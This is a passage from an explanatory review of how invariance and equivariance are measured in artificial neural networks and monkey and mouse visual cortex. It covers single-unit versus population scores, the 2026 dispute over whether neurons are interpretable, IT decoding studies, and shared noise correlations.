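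Now turn the image by 60 degrees. Each line becomes the next one, and the 120-degree line becomes horizontal. The features only trade places, but the units mix. If each line appears alone and equally often, the scores are:

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation of each unit with itself | −0.5 |
| Normalized variance of each unit | 1 |
| Best single-unit match, ignoring signs | 0.87 |
| Variance explained by a fitted linear map | 100% |

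Critics of per-unit scores have this kind of layer in mind. Its hidden action is a simple permutation of features, but no comparison between single units recovers it exactly.

When features are in superposition, a linear map fitted to the whole layer can also miss how a transformation changes the activations. Suppose unit 1 is 1 for feature A and −1 for feature B, and unit 2 is 1 for feature C and −1 for feature D. A transformation that swaps A with C but leaves B and D alone must send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and keep (−1, 0) fixed. No matrix can do both, because negating a matrix's input negates its output. The activations still change by a fixed, reversible rule, but the rule isn't linear.

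A superposed layer can also look more stable than it is. If a unit sums ten equally strong, independent features and a transformation scrambles one of them, the unit's activations before and after the transformation still have a correlation of 0.9. When every unit mixes many features, their scores all move towards the same average, as they do after a random rotation. A wide spread of scores would therefore be evidence against heavy mixing, at least for the features that the transformation affects.

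### Axes that separate networks share

If training placed features along arbitrary directions, the individual units of two separately trained networks would rarely correspond, even if the networks represented the same information. Khosla, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested for this correspondence in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They developed comparisons that depend on how single units respond, unlike CKA, which ignores any rotation of activation space. In both vision and hearing, networks and brains consistently favoured certain axes. The axes of networks trained on natural inputs also aligned with those in sensory areas of the brain.

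A layer's units would not line up in this way if they were arbitrary directions. The finding fits the earlier argument that a ReLU allows units to be permuted and rescaled but not freely mixed. Khosla and colleagues also showed that favouring some axes can reduce the wiring that later stages need.

However, not every unit has a counterpart. In the language models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, only 1.3 per cent of neurons passed the cut-off for a match in other copies of the model. Neither study compared responses to original inputs with responses to transformed copies, so units that correspond across networks may still not respond to a rotated image in an orderly way.

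### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Many researchers stopped studying neurons one at a time because so many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation. Cammarata, who helped publish the early evidence, now argues that researchers misinterpreted it.

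That evidence included a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses the combination, so the network was not storing the car feature there. According to an MIT Technology Review story summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata also found that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape common to both.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the retrained version. Neurons also remained easy to interpret in versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. These results bear more directly on equivariance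 than the language-model work because they concern image networks. They also suggest that how mixed a layer's units are depends partly on the network's design, so a per-unit score validated on one design may be less informative on another.

Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90 per cent of them have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These estimates depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

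*Media Monitor* reports that other researchers are sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people can explain under 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internal workings.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more detailed tests in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used only that description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are truly polysemantic.

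They also found that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. If image networks behave similarly, a stability score that weights all activations equally would mostly measure activity that has little effect.

That figure does not hold for other models. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9 per cent increase in 23 open models and found that the Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5 and 37.9 per cent of their neurons. In the image networks of Jang and colleagues, keeping only the top one per cent of responses was too strict. A stability score can reasonably ignore some weak activity, but one has to use ablation to check how much can be ignored.

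In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap defined a neuron's meaning by what it contributes, not only by what makes it fire. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which is based on how small changes inside the model affect its output. The lens averages these effects over many positions in text, some of which contribute mostly noise (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026).

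One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the name "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

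Even if each neuron has a single meaning that a researcher can read, the next layer still combines many neurons, and a task may require more than one. Arora and colleagues found that controlling a language model's behaviour on a grammar task took about 100 neurons.

All of this work concerns neurons inside the model's multilayer perceptron blocks, where a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so the findings don't support treating those coordinates as meaningful units. A researcher who scores a vision transformer one coordinate at a time therefore needs to know whether the activations come from inside these blocks or from the residual stream.

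### Units with one meaning can still exchange content

Whether a unit has one main meaning is a separate question from whether it responds independently to a transformation. The vertical-edge channel that exchanges content with the horizontal-edge channel has one meaning but does not respond independently. A unit that detects both cat faces and car fronts has two meanings, but it is perfectly invariant to horizontal flips if it responds to each as strongly as to its mirror image.

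Clean units therefore don't make a score reliable if it compares each unit only with itself. They help more with scores that match each channel with every other channel, because a feature held in one unit may move entirely to another. But a rotated feature can also fall between the orientations of two detectors, as may happen with the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

A version of the rotation test could measure how often a transformation moves one unit's content intact to another unit. A researcher would compute the best-match score on a layer's original units, then rotate activation space at random and compute it again, using the same rotation matrix for the original and the transformed images. Suppose a layer has 256 uncorrelated, equally strong channels, and the transformation moves each channel's content to another channel. The average best match is 1 for the original channels and about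 0.18 after the rotation, while a fitted linear map explains all the variance in both cases. If the transformation instead mixes all the channels thoroughly, the best match is about equally poor before and after the rotation. In a trained network, the size of the drop would show how much better single units are than random directions for tracking that transformation.

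## Single-neuron and population recordings in visual cortex

Neuroscientists have compared single-neuron and population measurements of visual stability for decades. Here, a neuron is a brain cell, and its response is the number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) it fires shortly after an image appears. Much of the evidence comes from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Researchers often compare IT with V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

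Monkeys easily recognise an object in different parts of their visual field, but most IT neurons respond quite differently when the object moves. In *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need to Underlie Position and Clutter*, Li, Cox and colleagues (2009) recorded 68 IT neurons while monkeys viewed simple shapes at three positions, all within 2 degrees of the centre of gaze (about the width of a thumb at arm's length). A neuron's response to its preferred shape fell by a median of 36 per cent from its best position to its worst.

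### Constant responses and constant preferences

Researchers can measure a neuron's tolerance by how much its response to a preferred object changes, or by whether it keeps preferring the same objects. These measures can disagree, as two invented neurons show:

| | Neuron 1: centre, shifted | Neuron 2: centre, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |
| Triangle | 5, 2.5 | 5, 10 |
| Cross | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
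| Normalized variance (NV) | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between positions | 1 | 0.23 |

Moving the shapes halves all of neuron 1's responses but doesn't change their order. Neuron 2 responds most to the star at the centre and to the triangle at the new position. Their NVs are almost equal, because NV measures how much the responses change, not whether their order changes. The correlation across shapes between responses at the two positions is 1 for neuron 1 and much lower for neuron 2.

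Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, measure tolerance with this correlation, using ten objects instead of three. Li and colleagues use a separability index. They put a neuron's responses in a table with a row for each shape and a column for each position, then test how well they can predict each entry by multiplying a factor for its shape by a factor for its position. If the factors are positive, the predicted ranking of shapes is the same at every position. Among the 32 neurons that clearly distinguished the shapes, the index averaged 0.68, compared with 0.02 for simulated V1 neurons.

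Whether neurons appear to trade selectivity for tolerance can depend on how tolerance is measured. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* (2016) defined tolerance as keeping the same preferences among shapes when size, position or orientation changes. It found that neurons with sharper preferences were also more tolerant, which contradicts the idea of a trade-off.

### Decoding objects at new positions and views

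To test a population, researchers represent its responses to an image as a list of numbers, one per neuron, and train a linear classifier to identify the object. They then keep the classifier's weights fixed and test it on positions, sizes or views absent from training. High accuracy means that a weighted sum learned under one condition can also be used to identify the object under another.

In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) recorded from more than 300 IT sites while monkeys viewed 77 pictures in eight categories. From a single presentation, a classifier using 256 sites chose the right category 94 per cent of the time (chance was 12.5 per cent) and the exact picture 72 per cent of the time (chance 1.3 per cent).

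To test generalization, they recorded 71 more sites and trained the classifier on pictures at one size and position. When they halved or doubled the pictures' size, or moved them by 2 or 4 degrees, accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent. Other classifiers could also read an object's approximate size and position from the same population. These recordings suggest that IT keeps at least some of this information, contrary to the traditional view, described by Higgins and colleagues, that the visual pathway gradually discards it.

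Ratan Murty and Arun measured single-neuron tolerance and population decoding in the same 127 neurons. They changed each object's size, position, rotation in the picture plane, or viewing angle, choosing the amounts so that all four changes altered the pixels equally. For the larger set of changes, 42 per cent of neurons had a statistically significant correlation between their responses to the original and altered objects for size and position, but only 28 per cent did for rotation and viewing angle. A classifier trained on the original images also did better on changes of size and position than on changes of rotation and viewing angle, though it beat chance on all four. The transformations therefore ranked in the same order on the single-neuron and population measures, and they also did so in VGG-16, a standard image network.

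For the smaller changes, the average single-neuron correlations did not differ significantly between transformations, but the population classifier did worse on new viewing angles than on the other three transformations.

Some individual neurons generalize well across positions. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (2017) describes classifiers that each used one neuron to tell two objects apart, first at one position and then at increasingly distant ones. Performance stayed almost constant with distance in the most lateral of the four areas studied and was much lower in the other three.

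Other properties are hard to read from any one neuron. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) reports that natural texture usually raises responses in V4, an area between V1 and IT, but at most recording sites a change in contrast can cancel the increase, so a weak response could mean no texture or low contrast. After the researchers removed the direction of population activity that varies with contrast, a linear classifier reliably distinguished low-contrast textures from high-contrast noise. This result is a biological counterpart of the earlier example in which two units output *t* + *c* and *t* − *c*, and the next layer has to combine them to recover tilt.

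### Which neurons make a good population

Li and colleagues asked what individual neurons must do for a population to recognise objects at any position. They showed monkeys a star, a triangle and a cross, alone or together, in 33 arrangements. A linear classifier then had to decide from the 68 neurons whether a given shape was present:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shape present anywhere, one shape per scene | 69.1% |
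| Shape present anywhere, one to three shapes per scene | 68.9% |
| Shape present at a particular position | 73.6% |

Extra shapes barely affected the classifier, although they reduced the neurons' responses to their preferred shapes by a median of 36 per cent. Li and colleagues report chance performance as 50 per cent, which is right for a classifier that puts its cut-off midway between the two average responses. But a shape appeared at a given position in only 7 of the 33 scenes, so always answering "no" would be correct 79 per cent of the time in the last task. The results show that the neurons carry information about both shape and position, but not that a classifier could use this information to recognise shapes reliably.

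To find out which properties mattered, Li and colleagues simulated populations of neurons. Each neuron had a preferred object and a preferred position, and its response fell smoothly as the stimulus moved away from either preference. Changing how quickly responses fell with position had little effect on recognising objects regardless of position, unless the fall-off was so steep that the population no longer covered all combinations of object and position. Only position-sensitive neurons encoded well where each object was.

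A small example shows how position-sensitive neurons can support stable recognition. Suppose two neurons both prefer the star, but one responds more strongly on the left and the other on the right:

| | Neuron 1: left, right | Neuron 2: left, right | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 10, 4 | 4, 10 | 14, 14 | 6, −6 |
| Triangle | 5, 2 | 2, 5 | 7, 7 | 3, −3 |

Neuron 1 fires 4 spikes for a star on the right and 5 for a triangle on the left, so no single cut-off on its response identifies the star. The sum of the two neurons' responses identifies the shape on either side, and the sign of their difference shows which side the shape is on.

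Li and colleagues then compared constant responses with constant preferences. They described each simulated neuron by a pattern on a grid, with objects along one axis and positions along the other. Rotating most of these patterns by 30 to 60 degrees made a neuron's preferred object depend on position. Populations whose neurons kept the same ranking of objects across positions were much better at recognising objects at any position, whatever the shape of the pattern. The constancy of the neurons' responses was a poor predictor of recognition performance. Results were similar for scenes with several objects, and adding more simulated V1 neurons did not make up for their changing preferences.

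A preserved ranking helps but is not strictly necessary. If each neuron in the example fired 2 spikes for the star and 4 for the triangle on its weaker side, both neurons would reverse their preference there, but the sums would still distinguish the shapes, with 12 spikes for the star and 9 for the triangle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other neurons can always compensate for one neuron's limitations. Their conclusion concerns populations in which all neurons have similar response patterns.

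Unlike Hung and colleagues, they also trained their classifiers on every position used in the test. They expect neurons with constant responses to help when an object appears in a new position, but their simulations did not test this. A low invariance score could therefore matter little unless a classifier is tested on a transformation it wasn't trained on.

### Noise that neurons share

A neuron's response to the same image varies between presentations. If this noise were independent across neurons, averaging over many of them would remove most of it, but neurons share some of it. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, illustrate this with 10,000 noisy readings of one number. If the readings are independent, their average has one ten-thousandth of the variance of a single reading. If reading 1 is independent but the rest are copies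 of each other, the plain average is hardly better than one reading. Giving half the total weight to reading 1 would halve the variance, but choosing that weight requires knowing that the other readings are copies.

Whether shared noise makes two images harder to tell apart depends on which image each neuron responds to more strongly. If two neurons both respond more strongly to image B than to image A, a shared upward fluctuation looks like a switch from A to B. If one responds more strongly to B and the other to A, the shared noise cancels when the next stage subtracts one response from the other.

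Researchers measure the effect of noise correlations by separately shuffling each neuron's responses across repeated presentations of one image. Each neuron keeps the same set of responses, but the noise is no longer correlated across neurons. Any change in how well the population then distinguishes images is due to the correlations.

Averbeck and colleagues report that the change is usually below 10 per cent for pairs of neurons. One study they review, in monkey V1, found that shuffling removed little information about whether two visual features belonged to the same object. But small effects in pairs can become large in populations, as the variance formula for correlated units also implies. In one model, correlations of at most 0.1 changed the information in a pair by less than 1 per cent but reduced the information in a few thousand neurons almost 25-fold.

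Averbeck and colleagues also describe simulations of two models of why V1 neurons prefer certain orientations. The models had the same average responses to each orientation and, on average, the same variability, but one always carried more information because its neurons' noise was correlated differently. Measuring one neuron at a time could not have revealed this difference.

The same problem affects the decoding results from IT. Hung et al. and Li et al. recorded their neurons or sites one after another and combined them as if the noise were independent. The accuracies they report are therefore for a shuffled population, and decoding accuracy for the real population could be higher or lower.

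### How information grows with population size

In *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding* (2020), Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues imaged 8,029 neurons, mostly in V1, across five mice, recording 1,031 to 2,191 neurons at once in each mouse. The mice saw striped patterns tilted 30 degrees to the left or right, several hundred times each. To measure how well the responses distinguished the two patterns, the researchers squared the distance between the average responses and divided it by the noise variance. This measure of information grew in proportion to the number of neurons in shuffled data, but levelled off at around 1,000 neurons in the real data.

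The reason becomes clearer if one splits the noise into perpendicular directions of population activity:

information = sum over directions of (signal along the direction)² / (noise variance along the direction)

Adding neurons increases the squared signal, but a direction's contribution stops growing if the noise variance along it grows equally fast. Rumyantsev and colleagues found that the largest noise direction was about ten times as strong as any other but did almost no harm, because it was nearly perpendicular to the signal. Much weaker noise in line with the signal caused the levelling off. A classifier that ignored the correlations did nearly as well as the best linear one, so taking the shared noise into account would have helped the next stage only slightly.

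Estimates of the ceiling depend on extrapolation. Rumyantsev and colleagues fitted a curve to their data on which 1,000 neurons hold about two-thirds of the maximum information, 2,000 hold about four-fifths, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 10,000. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations* (2021) extrapolates from hundreds of neurons in mouse V1 and predicts that 95 per cent requires tens of thousands, still far fewer than V1 contains.

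Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, conclude instead that information has no upper limit as the population grows, though they agree that correlations make the code redundant. They analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice and examined how all the noise directions change as the population grows, whereas Rumyantsev and colleagues had kept only the five dimensions that best separated the two patterns. Moosavi and colleagues argue that the many weak noise directions determine whether information is limited, because even a small signal contributes a lot of information where there is little noise. In one mouse, they estimate that information grows roughly with the square root of the number of neurons, so doubling the population adds about 43 per cent.

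Correlations can also help. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke cite recordings from the retina and cortex in which particular patterns of shared noise improved the code.

### From cortex to artificial networks

Neuroscientists record a small sample of neurons, often chosen because they respond to the test images. In a network, a researcher can record every unit in a layer, including dead units and those that don't respond to the images. An average over a whole layer is therefore not directly comparable with an average over selected IT neurons, even if both use the same score.

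An artificial network usually has no trial-to-trial noise, so the relevant correlations come from different images and from transformations of the same image. The shuffling test still works if transformed copies of each image replace repeated presentations and each unit's responses to those copies are shuffled separately. For example, the earlier pair of units that swap values when an image flips has activations (4, 0) for the plain image and (0, 4) for the flipped one, so their sum is always 4. Reversing the order for one unit gives (4, 4) and (0, 0), with sums of 8 and 0. Each unit's variance across transformations is unchanged, but the sum is no longer invariant. If shuffling makes objects harder to decode from a layer, the layer's stability depends partly on how its units change together, which per-unit scores can't measure.

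Results about noise limits apply less directly to transformations, because noise is unpredictable and carries no information about the image, while a transformation changes activations in a repeatable way that later layers can learn to correct or use. The closest equivalent of harmful shared noise is a transformation that makes one object look like another. An upside-down 6, for example, produces nearly the same activations as a 9, and no weighting of the units can separate them.

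Constant preference is easy to measure in a network by correlating, across images, each unit's responses to the originals with its responses to the transformed copies. Unlike correlations within a feature map, this also works after global pooling. A unit that merely responds more weakly to every transformed image still scores 1, but one that swaps responses with another unit under the transformation can score near 0, so the measure doesn't solve the problem of channel permutations.

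The IT recordings also do not establish equivariance. Decoding an object at a new position shows that some weighted sum of the responses is stable enough to identify it, and decoding the position shows that the population keeps that information. Neither result shows whether one fixed rule turns the responses at the old position into those at the new one for every object. Some of the same axes of activity are prominent in brains and trained networks, but that finding doesn't identify such a rule either. A researcher could test for one by fitting a map between the two sets of population responses on some objects and checking its predictions on others, as Lenc and Vedaldi did with new images.
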